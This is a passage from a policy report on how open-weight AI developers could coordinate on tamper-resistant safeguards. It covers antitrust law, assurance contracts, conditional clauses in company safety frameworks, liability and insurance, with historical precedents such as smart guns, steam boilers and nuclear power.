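Antitrust (competition) law stops companies from agreeing to compete less with each other, so it limits what a consortium of rivals can do. Joint research usually carries little legal risk. Under a 1984 US statute, courts must weigh its benefits against its harms, and a joint venture that notifies the authorities risks lower damages. Companies can usually also warn each other about attacks, as long as they don't discuss prices or commercial plans. The Frontier Model Forum says its information exchange includes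 arrangements to comply with antitrust law.

Antitrust law can prohibit an agreement between competitors even if its purpose is safety. An American engineers' society forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978. Courts would presumably also reject it from AI developers that agreed on a minimum price so that they could all afford better safeguards. An agreement to delay releases is also legally risky, because it keeps products off the market, though courts might accept a short delay for testing.

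Companies can use cooperation on safety to do less of it. In 1969 the US government accused the big American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay the technology, and they settled the case. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to clean exhaust fumes better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the arrangement. A consortium of AI developers could similarly treat its minimum level of tamper resistance as an unspoken maximum. To guard against this, its rules should say that members may exceed the minimum and advertise that they do.

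Punishing developers that break a standard raises the hardest legal questions. Under European guidelines, a standard is more likely to be acceptable if anyone can help to write it, anyone can use it on fair terms and nobody has to follow it. But a standard that nobody has to follow won't solve a prisoner's dilemma. If the members of a consortium jointly refuse to do business with a developer as punishment, they risk being accused of organising a boycott. They could instead ask the government to make the standard compulsory, much as the makers of non-prescription drugs did after the Tylenol murders. American law generally protects companies that lobby together, even if the rule they want would hurt a competitor.

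### When a safety rule keeps out small developers

Established companies can also abuse the standards process. In 1980 the makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring learned that an American fire-safety association was about to approve cheaper plastic pipes. They recruited hundreds of people to join the association, attend its annual meeting and vote no, and the proposal narrowly failed. A plastic-pipe maker sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the steel companies could not claim immunity from antitrust law just because governments routinely adopted the association's code.

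Large AI developers could put small competitors at a disadvantage without packing a meeting to win a vote. A requirement that is reasonable for a large developer can be too expensive for a small one, because much of the cost is the same for both. If a full tampering test costs $500,000, it adds 2.5% to the cost of a $20 million training run but 50% to the cost of a $1 million one. Companies that mainly sell closed models would have a further reason to favour expensive rules for open models, which compete with theirs. Small developers therefore have good reason to be suspicious of proposed rules, and this is one reason to let them vote on the rules as well as comment on them.

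A consortium can avoid most of this damage by applying its requirement only to models that would add to the dangerous capabilities already available. Nearly all small models would then be exempt. It could pay for testing the models that aren't exempt from a common fund, to which members contribute in proportion to their revenue. It should not exempt companies for being small, because a start-up's model could be the best available for hacking.

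## Conditional commitments

A developer that would protect its models if its competitors did the same may still not want to go first. It can avoid going first by making a conditional commitment, a promise to act that binds only if specified others also promise or act. The simplest kind is an assurance contract, in which each developer signs a statement such as "I will invest if at least *k* of us sign". If fewer than *k* sign, no developer has to invest. Some crowdfunding sites work the same way, charging backers only if a project reaches its funding target.

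*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) describes a town that has to build a dike before a river floods. A resident who works on the dike while the others stay at home loses 100. If everyone works, each gains 900, but a resident who stays at home while the others finish the dike gains 950. Suppose the mayor announces that work will start only if enough people turn up to finish the job. Nobody can waste effort now, but a selfish resident still prefers 950 to 900 and stays at home. The mayor then announces that work will start only if everybody turns up. Now if any resident stays at home, there will be no dike, so each resident chooses between 900 and nothing.

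### Five developers and one contract

The five developers from the earlier examples could sign such a contract. In the assurance game, each developer spends $2 million to invest and gets $3 million back, but only if all five invest. Without a contract, investing is worthwhile for a developer only if it is at least about 90% sure that each of the others will invest. Under a contract with *k* = 5, it gains $1 million if everyone signs and loses nothing if somebody refuses. As long as signatories keep their promises, a developer can sign even if it has no confidence that the others will.

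A developer does need some confidence that the others will sign if signing costs money. Suppose each developer spends $50,000 on lawyers and negotiations. Signing then pays on average if the chance that the other four all sign is above 5%, so each of them must be about 47% likely to sign. Tabarrok warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling. A developer that expects another to refuse saves its $50,000 by refusing too, and the others can reason the same way.

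In the prisoner's dilemma, each investment costs $2 million and brings $0.8 million to every developer. The table shows the payoffs if exactly *k* developers sign. The last column gives the chance that at least *k* sign if each independently has a 90% chance of signing.

| Signatures required (*k*) | Payoff to each signatory | Payoff to each developer outside | Total for all five | Chance of success |
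|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +$0.4 million | +$2.4 million | $6 million | 99% |
| 4 | +$1.2 million | +$3.2 million | $8 million | 92% |
| 5 | +$2 million | Nobody outside | $10 million | 59% |

With *k* = 3, a fourth developer gets $2.4 million by staying out and $1.2 million by joining, so it stays out. The 99% is too high because every developer would rather be one of the two outside, and if they all wait for the others to sign, the contract may never get three signatures.

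With *k* = 5, every signature is needed. A developer that refuses gets nothing instead of $2 million, so it can't free ride. But a single missing signature blocks the deal, even if the developer's legal department is just slow. If all eleven developers in the table near the start of this report had to sign, and each was independently 90% likely to, the chance of success would be 31%.

In the pure externality case, each developer loses $1.5 million even if all five invest, so no threshold would make committing worthwhile. The contract would guarantee that the others invest too, but that guarantee isn't worth $2 million to any developer.

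In the other two games, a developer has little to lose and a lot to gain by signing a contract with *k* = 5. A developer that refuses probably expects to lose even if everybody complies, or doesn't trust the others to keep their promises. Offering developers a real contract may therefore reveal more about which game they are in than asking them would.

### Paying signatories if the deal fails

Tabarrok's own proposal, the dominant assurance contract, deals with pessimism by paying signatories a bonus if too few sign. It is named after the dominant strategy, a choice that is best whatever the others do. Suppose a foundation promises $100,000 to each signatory if fewer than five developers sign. In the assurance game, a developer that signs gets $1 million if the others all sign and $100,000 if they don't, while one that refuses gets nothing either way. So all five sign, and the foundation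 pays nothing. At worst it would owe four signatories $400,000. The bonus only has to be larger than the cost of signing, which was $50,000 in the example above.

The bonus works less well at lower thresholds. With *k* = 3 in the prisoner's dilemma, Tabarrok's analysis implies that three developers sign and the other two still free-ride. In the pure externality, four developers sign to collect the bonus, and the fifth refuses because signing would cost it $1.5 million. The foundation then pays $400,000 and gets no tamper resistance.

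An organiser also won't know exactly how much each developer stands to gain. Tabarrok considers a profit-seeking organiser who knows only that the values people place on the good are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. For a group of five, ignoring the cost of the good itself, this organiser would do best to require three signatures, and the contract would then take effect only half the time.

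Laboratory experiments support the basic idea. In *Breaking Ground*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2026) had participants play the owners of separate assets that were worth more together, such as neighbouring plots of land. A sale went through only if enough owners agreed, and those who held out could earn more than those who sold. By the second half of the sessions, groups reached the threshold nearly twice as often when owners who agreed to sell got a bonus if the deal failed. The holdouts had much the same incentives as the developers outside a contract with *k* = 3, so a bonus may help even where it can't end free riding. But a company that signs also gives up some control over its future products, and a modest bonus may not make up for that.

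### What the contract has to settle

These results assume that signatories keep their promises. Ensuring that they do is also a difficulty in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), which applies an assurance contract to AI firms. Each firm promises to donate a large share of any enormous future profits, but is bound only once all competitors have signed. The promise makes winning less valuable, which reduces the temptation to neglect safety.

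In Bova and colleagues' model, firms often gain by joining and rarely want to withdraw after they learn how far ahead or behind they are. However, the model assumes that a disaster would hurt every firm equally, so it excludes cases where the harm falls only on outsiders. The researchers also acknowledge that a winning firm might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. A promise about tamper resistance is easier to enforce in this respect, because it comes due when the developer releases its next model.

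The developers first need a measurable trigger, meaning an event that makes the promise binding. If the promise binds when competitors sign, a developer risks investing in tamper resistance while those competitors break their word. If it binds only when competitors have protected their models, everyone can wait for somebody else to go first. The best compromise is probably a contract that takes effect once enough developers have signed and covers every model whose pretraining starts after a fixed date. This leaves out models already in training, whose data filters developers can no longer change cheaply.

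The contract also has to define which models are capable enough to need protection. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Jakub Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, with perplexity as a shared metric. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. It would be a poor guide to which models need tamper resistance, though it is easy to calculate. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 tied on a broad index of ability, yet GLM-5.3 was much better at building attacks. A contract would need separate tests for hacking and biology.

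Verification has to come before the developer publishes the weights. A week after Pachocki's proposal, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits with safeguards in place before each step up in capability, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Open-weight models need the same order, since a developer can't add a safeguard to copies that people have already downloaded. An independent tester would therefore receive the weights early, try to remove the safeguards on an agreed budget, and report by an agreed date. Without that date, a slow tester could make a developer lose much of its lead.

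Open-weight developers have an advantage here over closed ones because they plan to publish the weights anyway. If the tester leaked them, the developer would lose a few weeks' head start rather than its whole business. Anyone can also repeat the test after the release, as Anthropic did with GLM-5.3 within a month. A developer that breaks its promise is therefore quite likely to get caught, though too late to prevent the harm.

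The offer to sign needs a deadline as well, or each developer can keep waiting to see what the others do. An organiser could also reward developers who sign early. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, tested a bonus that went only to early contributors, and only if the fundraising failed. It was very effective at getting people to contribute early, and more projects reached their target.

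### Responding to a breach

Under most contracts, a court can order the party at fault to stop or to put things right, but it can't recall a published model. The developers therefore have to agree on other consequences in advance. Each could leave a deposit with a third party and forfeit it if they publish a model that fails the test.

The size of the deposit depends on whether it is meant to deter a developer from breaking its promise or to compensate the others if it does. In the assurance game, a developer that breaks its promise gives up its own gain of $1 million. If it also wins customers worth $1.5 million, as in the earlier example about hacking data, it comes out $0.5 million ahead. Any deposit above $0.5 million would deter it, provided it is sure to get caught. But the other four developers lose $3 million each, so compensating them would take $12 million. Small developers might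 struggle to raise that much, and requiring it could drive them away.

If one developer breaks its commitment, the others could respond by ending their own investment in tamper resistance. Threatening this beforehand would be reasonable, but carrying it out would leave the public with several unprotected models instead of one. It would also punish an honest mistake as severely as cheating.

Suspending the commitment only for the affected capability would do less damage than suspending all of it. If a developer publishes a model that is good at hacking and has removable safeguards, protecting other models that are no better at hacking does little to stop people who are willing to switch to it. Other developers could stop protecting those models against misuse for hacking but keep their biology filters. They would still have to protect any model that is clearly better at hacking than the one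 already released. The contract would have to specify in advance how to compare models, so that the threshold for requiring protection doesn't gradually rise.

### When a competitor's release excuses a developer

Some companies have written conditions about competitors into their safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's condition allows it to do less if another developer does less, whereas an assurance contract would commit it to do more if others do more.

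OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires models that reach "High" capability to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before release. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If another developer releases a model at this level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for the same capability. To do so, it must rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.

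The clause sensibly allows for displacement, but its effect depends heavily on how tamper-resistant developers' models are to begin with. Suppose five developers have the same clause, and stripping the safeguards from any of their models costs $100,000. None of them has grounds to lower that cost, so the high standard lasts. Then a sixth developer releases an equally capable model that costs $1,200 to strip, which is Anthropic's lower estimate for GLM-5.3. If the five judge that the overall risk won't rise, each may now lower its own stripping cost to $1,300. The clause keeps them from undercutting the sixth developer, but it lets them drop almost to the same level.

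If all six had started at $1,200, the clause would have left them there. It permits OpenAI to lower safeguards when a competitor's are weak but doesn't require it to raise them again when the competitor improves.

The condition about overall risk protects best against such a slide, because weaker safeguards would still add risk from the misusers who don't switch models. However, OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met, and an independent tester could do this more convincingly.

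Developers could also make a clause less fragile by tolerating some defection. Suppose five developers each promise to keep investing as long as at least three of the other four do. If one drops out, the remaining four each still have three others investing, so they carry on. If a second drops out, the remaining three each have only two, and all of them are free to stop. A clause that required all four others to invest would have collapsed after the first departure. But under a pure weakest link, the four that carry on each pay $2 million for nothing. Tolerance makes more sense when they keep part of the benefit, for example because the developer that left has a much weaker model.

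OpenAI's clause has not yet mattered for its open-weight models, because gpt-oss did not reach the High level. The framework does treat the release of weights as a reason for a new review, and it calls for tests that include fine-tuning if OpenAI plans to publish the weights. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026 after its Astra model neared a critical threshold for hacking, so the 2025 wording may not last. The article also puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing, so permission to relax such measures could be quite valuable.

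### Anthropic's change in February 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic introduced a new version of its safety framework, which separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Some of the recommendations had been unilateral commitments in the old version, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. For example, Anthropic recommends that developers of sufficiently capable models make a convincing case that they are not substantially raising the risk of a catastrophe. It says it will promote such measures, but it doesn't promise to follow them if others don't.

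Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported. A developer in either an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma would reason this way, but a company that simply found its old promises too burdensome would say the same thing.

The unconditional part limits how far Anthropic's standards can fall. For example, according to GovAI, Anthropic keeps at least its third level of protection for models that reach its chemical and biological weapons thresholds, whatever other developers do. OpenAI's clause has no comparable fixed minimum, since the lowest level it allows depends on the other developer. Like the February version, the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

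However, a recommendation to the industry is weaker than an assurance contract. To turn a recommendation into a contract, a company would have to name the competitors it wants to sign, set a date, and commit to being bound once they have signed. Some employees of AI companies seem to want something similar for AI development as a whole. In July 2026, 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that describes the intense pressure on each company not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing development together.

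Companies sometimes act alone. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed its latest model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company might wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The delay depended on Anthropic's own progress, not on its competitors' actions. It could reassure competitors that Anthropic is serious, but it gave them no extra reason to wait, because they benefited from the delay whether or not they reciprocated.

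### New Jersey's smart-gun law

A badly chosen trigger can prevent what a conditional rule is meant to encourage. In 2002 New Jersey passed a law on personalised handguns, or smart guns, which only an authorised user can fire. Supporters hoped these guns would stop children from shooting someone with a parent's gun. The state's definition requires a permanent feature that nobody can deactivate, according to the gun-control group Giffords, so the feature is much like a tamper-resistant safeguard.

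No smart guns were on sale in 2002, so New Jersey's legislature made its mandate conditional. Dealers in the state would have to stop selling other handguns three years after smart guns reached the market anywhere in the United States. This must have looked reasonable, because it gave manufacturers time to show that the technology worked before anyone had to buy it.

But it also gave opponents of the mandate a reason to keep the first smart gun off the market, even in other states. In 2014 a Maryland gun dealer announced that he would sell one, received death threats and dropped the plan. New Jersey Democrats later argued that gun-rights advocates had delayed development to avoid starting the three-year clock, according to the gun blog The Truth About Guns.

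The law's main sponsor, Loretta Weinberg, conceded in 2014 that the mandate had become an obstacle, "the exact opposite of what we really intended to do" (MPR News, *A New Jersey law that's kept smart guns off shelves nationwide*, 2014). She offered to repeal it if the National Rifle Association publicly agreed not to stand in the way of smart guns. This was itself a conditional commitment, but the association had little reason to accept it because the mandate placed no burden on its members as long as nobody sold a smart gun.

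New Jersey Legislature's *NJ S101* (2019) replaced the mandate. Under the new law, a state commission approves smart guns, and dealers then have to offer them for sale. Dealers can still sell ordinary handguns, so opponents have much less to lose when the first model is approved.

The old trigger condition was not the only reason for the delay. Engineers in New Jersey still had technical problems to solve in 2014 and expected to need up to two more years. Hostility to smart guns also predates the law. In 2000, gun owners boycotted Smith & Wesson after it reached an agreement with the federal government that included work on smart guns. Nobody can say how soon smart guns would have gone on sale without the mandate, but even its sponsor thought it had made matters worse.

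### Triggers that opponents can't block

Developers could easily repeat New Jersey's mistake. Suppose they all promise to adopt strong tamper resistance once any one of them releases a model whose safeguards cost at least $100,000 to remove. The first to succeed would then impose a burden on all the others. They would have reason to dispute its results, and a developer that disliked the promise would have reason not to try hard.

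AI developers have less control over the technology than gun makers and dealers did, because outside researchers have invented and published some of the most promising methods. No developer can keep a published filter off the market, but researchers need developers' help to test it on the largest models, so developers could still delay proof that it works.

A fixed date is harder to obstruct, but it may arrive before any method is good enough. The first obligation should therefore be one developers can already meet, such as running a common tampering test and publishing the result. A stricter duty could follow once an independent tester finds that a published method works on large models. The contract should require developers to give the tester access, so they can't prevent the finding by refusing to cooperate. It could also compensate the developer that tries the method first, which would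 otherwise pay for experiments that benefit everyone.

Opponents can also block a contract that takes effect only after a set number of developers sign. If *k* = 5, a developer that would lose from universal tamper resistance can prevent it by not signing, much as opponents of New Jersey's smart-gun mandate could prevent it by keeping smart guns out of shops. A lower threshold removes this veto but lets some developers free-ride. Some treaties have dealt with the same problem by restricting trade with countries that stay out.

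Developers have no such weapon, but four of them could sign a contract that lapses after one generation of models unless the fifth has joined. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the fifth developer would get $3.2 million in the first generation by staying out, and nothing afterwards. If it joined at once, it would get $2 million in every generation, so it would do better to join if it expected at least two generations. The threat is believable because each of the four would save money by not investing once the contract no longer required it to.

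## Liability, insurance and public payment

Developers can't solve a pure externality by agreement among themselves, because each of them would lose by complying even if all the others complied too. Someone outside the industry has to change their incentives. Courts and lawmakers can make developers pay for the harm their models enable, which also gives insurers a reason to care about that harm. Governments can also pay developers to take precautions.

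### How liability changes the game

In the pure-externality example, universal investment costs each of five developers $2 million, brings each of them only $0.5 million, and spares outsiders $50 million in harm. Suppose each developer is liable for a fifth of that harm. If all five invest, each avoids $10 million in compensation, so its private benefit *b* rises to $10.5 million. Investing pays on average when 10.5*P* > 2, where *P* is the chance that all four others invest, so *P* only has to exceed about 19%. The developers are now in an assurance game in which coordination is fairly easy. Liability for a much smaller share of the harm would also create an assurance game.

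| Share of the harm each developer pays | Private benefit | Required chance that all four others invest | Required chance for each of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.5 million | Investing never pays | Investing never pays |
| 3% | $2 million | 100%, just to break even | 100% |
| 5% | $3 million | 67% | 90% |
| 10% | $5.5 million | 36% | 78% |
| 20% | $10.5 million | 19% | 66% |

Splitting liability equally is simple, but courts normally charge whoever caused the harm. Suppose only the developer whose model the attacker used has to pay. If the safeguards on all five models are equally easy to remove, each developer expects to pay $10 million. A developer that protects its model spends $2 million and avoids the $10 million, because attackers switch to its competitors' models. The last developer without protection would owe the full $50 million. Investing is therefore profitable whatever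 the others do, so no developer has to trust the others to invest too. Under this rule, displacement strengthens a developer's reasons to invest instead of weakening them as it usually does.

The rule works only if victims can show which model the attacker used. If they can show this in a fraction *t* of cases, the first developer to invest saves $10 million × *t*, which exceeds the cost of investing only if *t* is above 20%.

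### Who pays when someone strips a model

Tracing an attack to a particular open-weight model is difficult. An attacker can turn off watermarks and avoid leaving any record of their activity, as *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains. Investigators might find the model on a seized computer, but the break-in itself usually doesn't reveal which model the attacker used to plan it.

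In the US, liability depends mostly on tort law, the general law of civil wrongs, which courts apply case by case. A victim typically has to prove that the developer was careless and that this caused the harm. The developer can answer that a criminal altered the model and then misused it. That defence is weaker if the developer could have foreseen the crime, and companies such as Nvidia have publicly conceded that people can weaken the safeguards on open models. There seems to be no leading case on this question. A lawyer told Claims Journal that AI lawsuits have so far mostly concerned matters such as intellectual property, privacy, discrimination and what companies tell their shareholders (republished in Carrier Management, 2026).

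Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, thinks tort law is a poor fit for frontier AI because judges and juries without expertise would set the first real standards, on whatever subjects the first lawsuits happened to raise. He also observes that a developer can always take stronger precautions with a closed model. A court might therefore consider publishing the weights careless in itself, or it might apply a lower standard to open models, and developers can't plan for both.

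A rule based on carelessness also lets a tampering test become evidence against the developer that ran it, so a cautious legal department might prefer not to test. If a test shows that anyone can remove the model's safeguards for $1,200 and the developer publishes the model anyway, a victim's lawyer will seek the results.

Strict liability avoids this, because the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive takes this approach for software, including AI, that comes onto the market after 9 December 2026. The victim has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage. The maker can't exclude its liability by contract, and it isn't excused just because a third party contributed to the harm. A model with easily removed safeguards could count as defective if people are entitled to expect stronger safeguards.

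The directive leaves large gaps, however. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Alibaba and Meta publish models to support their businesses, so the exemption may not cover them, but a court would have to decide. Only individuals can claim, mainly for injury and for damage to private property or data, so a company shut down by hackers could not. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and passes it on also counts as its maker. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) places liability for modified models on those who deploy them. That may be fair, but deployers could be anonymous, and it is unclear how much the original developer would owe. Gomes finds a similar gap in the EU's AI Act, where people who modify a model take on a provider's duties only if the change is significant, and removing safeguards takes far too little computing to count.

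Even a clear rule may not reach every developer:

- **Insolvency.** A start-up with $100 million in assets can't lose more than that. If a safeguard cuts the chance of a $10 billion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point, it is worth $10 million to the public and $100,000 to the start-up.
- **Foreign developers.** A victim who wins in an American court may never collect from a company in China. If four developers are liable and the fifth isn't, the four protect their models and attackers use the fifth.
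- **Licences.** Free licences usually disclaim all liability. This doesn't bind a stranger whom an attacker harms, but it does bind the businesses that accept the licence, and usually also their insurers if they try to recover a payout from the developer. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) likewise notes that a contract can shift liability between the original developer and a company that adapts the model.

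Liability can also be too strict. Suppose a model would earn its developer $20 million, bring users $200 million in benefits and enable $50 million of harm. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $30 million by publishing, so it wouldn't publish, and users would lose far more than potential victims gained. The law could limit liability to the harm that reasonable tamper resistance would have prevented, but courts would then have to decide what resistance was reasonable and how much harm it would have prevented.

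### How insurers make clients more careful

A developer might ignore a small chance of a huge lawsuit in five years, but is less likely to ignore an annual insurance bill. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurers can reduce harm in this way, especially from rare disasters. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which has a commercial interest in the idea, but he describes many cases in which insurers failed.

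An insurer's first tool for encouraging better safeguards is a lower premium. Suppose a developer buys $100 million of cover. With weak safeguards, it has a 2% chance each year of a claim for the full amount, so the insurer expects to pay $2 million a year. Better safeguards cost $1 million a year and cut the chance to 0.5%, which lowers expected claims to $0.5 million. According to Trout, insurers typically aim to pay out 40% to 60% of their premiums in claims. At 50%, better safeguards cut the annual premium from $4 million to $1 million, which saves the developer $2 million a year after paying for the safeguards.

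If the insurer can't tell good safeguards from bad ones, it charges every developer the same and this saving disappears. The developer is then less careful than it would be without insurance, because the insurer pays for the damage. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers can limit it by making the developer pay the first part of any loss.

The insurer can also require precautions as a condition of coverage. Cyber insurers have come to agree on some basic ones, such as a second proof of identity at login, and an AI insurer could similarly require a data filter or a tampering test.

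To enforce its conditions, the insurer has to inspect an open-weight model before release. A higher premium next year might make the developer's next model safer, but claims over the old one could arrive long after the policy has ended. Insurers had this problem with asbestos, where lawsuits came decades after workers breathed in the dust. An insurer would probably do better to charge once per release, at a price that covers the whole period in which the model could be dangerous.

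If a risk looks too uncertain, the insurer can exclude it from the policy. The developer then bears that loss, which may make it more careful if it knows about the exclusion and has the money to pay. Finally, the insurer can refuse the client. Refusal threatens only developers that need insurance because the law or their customers require it. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) gives the example of terrorism cover after the attacks of September 2001. Insurers stopped selling it or charged far more, banks often wouldn't lend without it, and major construction projects came to a halt.

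Insurers don't always reduce harm, because they pay for liability, which is sometimes cheaper to reduce. Some cyber insurers have supplied lawyers who withheld an investigation's findings from the client to avoid creating evidence of negligence. An AI insurer could advise against tampering tests for the same reason. Trout favours clear, strict liability partly because it reduces the benefit of such tactics.

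### Why stripped models are hard to insure

To do any of this for tamper resistance, an insurer needs a client that is liable for misuse, a risk it can measure, and some evidence about losses. It can already measure part of the risk. Within a month of GLM-5.3's release, Anthropic had worked out how much it cost to remove the model's safeguards, and an insurer could commission the same test before a model is released. It is much harder to estimate how many people would misuse a model without safeguards and how much damage they would do.

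*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses six tests of whether a risk is insurable. Losses should be random, predictable, independent of each other and limited in size. The premium should suit both insurer and client, and the client shouldn't be causing the loss on purpose. Misuse of a model stripped of its safeguards does badly on independence and size, because thousands of people can use the same file and one of them could cause a disaster. Trout puts the upper limit of commercial insurance at about $20 billion. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the company's prospectus warned that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. Anthropic's insurance had not paid all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

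The lack of loss data may be the smaller problem. Insurers began to cover nuclear reactors with hardly any accidents to learn from. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation. The government had estimated once in 20,000 years, and later experience showed that the insurers were closer. Every year, American insurers also have to estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks, and AI Frontiers recommends adapting this exercise to AI.

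Displacement is a further difficulty, because an insurer that covers only one developer is content if attackers switch to another developer's model and another company gets the claim. An insurer that covers all five pays either way, so it would want all of them to protect their models. Trout similarly points out that a fireproof house also protects its neighbours, which matters little to the owner but a great deal to a company that insures the whole street.

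For this reason among others, he proposes that AI companies form a mutual, an insurer owned by its clients. If they don't, the government could require them to carry catastrophe insurance. It would also have to stop them from meeting the requirement with a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. A captive is unlikely to be strict with its parent, and Google and Microsoft already have captives.

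### The AI insurance market in 2025 and 2026

Until recently, ordinary business policies covered many AI losses because nothing in them excluded AI. Insurers have been adding exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes the broadest, which removes cover under a general liability policy for injury and damage "arising out of" a model that can produce text, images, audio, video or code. The insurer Berkley went further with what it calls an absolute AI exclusion for several kinds of professional and management policy.

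A Verisk vice-president told Claims Journal, in the article Carrier Management republished in July, that he didn't know how many insurers were using the new wording. In October, the head of Marsh, a large insurance broker, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). By November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through both general and professional policies. An entrepreneur in the field interviewed for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) said most companies had not bought separate AI cover.

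Specialist insurers are starting to cover risks that the exclusions leave uninsured. Leung and colleagues counted 14 products that explicitly cover some AI risk. Munich Re has insured clients since 2018 against declining model performance. Armilla, which started selling cover through the Lloyd's market in April 2025, emphasises false answers and AI liability more broadly. In September 2026 CFC added AI to its intellectual property policy (McGee (2026), *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*). A month later the start-up Harbor raised $10 million. It plans to monitor all of a client's AI agents, block their bad decisions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million* (2026).

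AIUC combines insurance with an audit standard, AIUC-1, which Fortune (2025) compares to the security certificates that software firms show to large customers. The audit covers problems such as harmful outputs and unsafe tool use. The Cloud Security Alliance describes the standard as most relevant to organisations that deploy AI agents.

No insurer seems to ask how hard it is to strip a model's safeguards. Leung and colleagues sorted 55 threats into groups, such as attacks on agents, supply-chain failures and misuse by people, and none of the groups is specifically about tampering with a published model. Insurers' current clients are unlikely to ask for cover against such tampering, because they mostly use AI models and want cover for what their own copy does. If a criminal strips another copy of the same model and attacks a stranger, the client has no loss and its insurer has no claim to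 pay. Insurers will take an interest in tamper resistance only if their client is the developer and the law makes the developer liable for such attacks.

Better insurance for AI users wouldn't fix developers' underinvestment in tamper resistance, though it might be useful for other reasons. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants a stronger insurance market so that companies adopt AI faster. That gives insurers reason to check for agents that make costly mistakes. Experience with cyber insurance also suggests that effective checks could take a long time to develop. After two decades and more than $14 billion in premiums, insurers' checks on their clients still fall short of what policymakers expected, according to FDD's *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report* (2026). Trout replies that cyber insurance has been profitable, so insurers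 must be pricing the risk reasonably well overall. Both can be right, because an insurer can make money on average without knowing which clients are careless.

### Steam boilers

Insurers have been good at preventing some kinds of accident. Steam boilers exploded often in the nineteenth century. In 1866, a year after exploding boilers sank the steamboat Sultana and killed more than a thousand people, engineers and businessmen in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. Its engineers examined a boiler before the company would insure it and regularly afterwards. Much of the premium paid for these inspections, so a factory owner was buying expert advice as much as compensation.

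This needed little from the law at first, because owners stood to lose their own factories in an explosion. But some owners chose to go without insurance, and serious explosions continued. In 1905 one killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The state then wrote detailed rules for boilers, and American mechanical engineers published a national code a few years later. States also began to require inspections and commonly accepted those that insurers were already carrying out.

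Insurers have less reason to prevent harm when the loss falls on someone other than their customers. Their engineers became seriously involved in workplace safety only after American states made employers liable for injured workers in the 1910s. Trout reports that injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, though factories also changed in many other ways.

### Nuclear power

A nuclear accident is a better comparison for stripped models than a boiler explosion, because it can harm thousands of people outside the plant. In the 1950s American utilities were reluctant to build reactors because no insurer would cover the possible damage. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made operators responsible for paying, required them to carry insurance, and promised government money for losses above that, with a cap on the total. A later amendment made operators give up most of their legal defences after a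 serious accident, so victims wouldn't have to prove negligence.

Insurers responded by pooling their money in what is now American Nuclear Insurers. It inspects each plant and adds a surcharge if it finds problems. Trout reports that the surcharges correlate with the assessments of both the government regulator and INPO, the industry's inspection body, so the insurers seem to be able to tell which plants are worse. It is harder to tell how much the insurers improved safety, because the other two organisations inspect the same plants.

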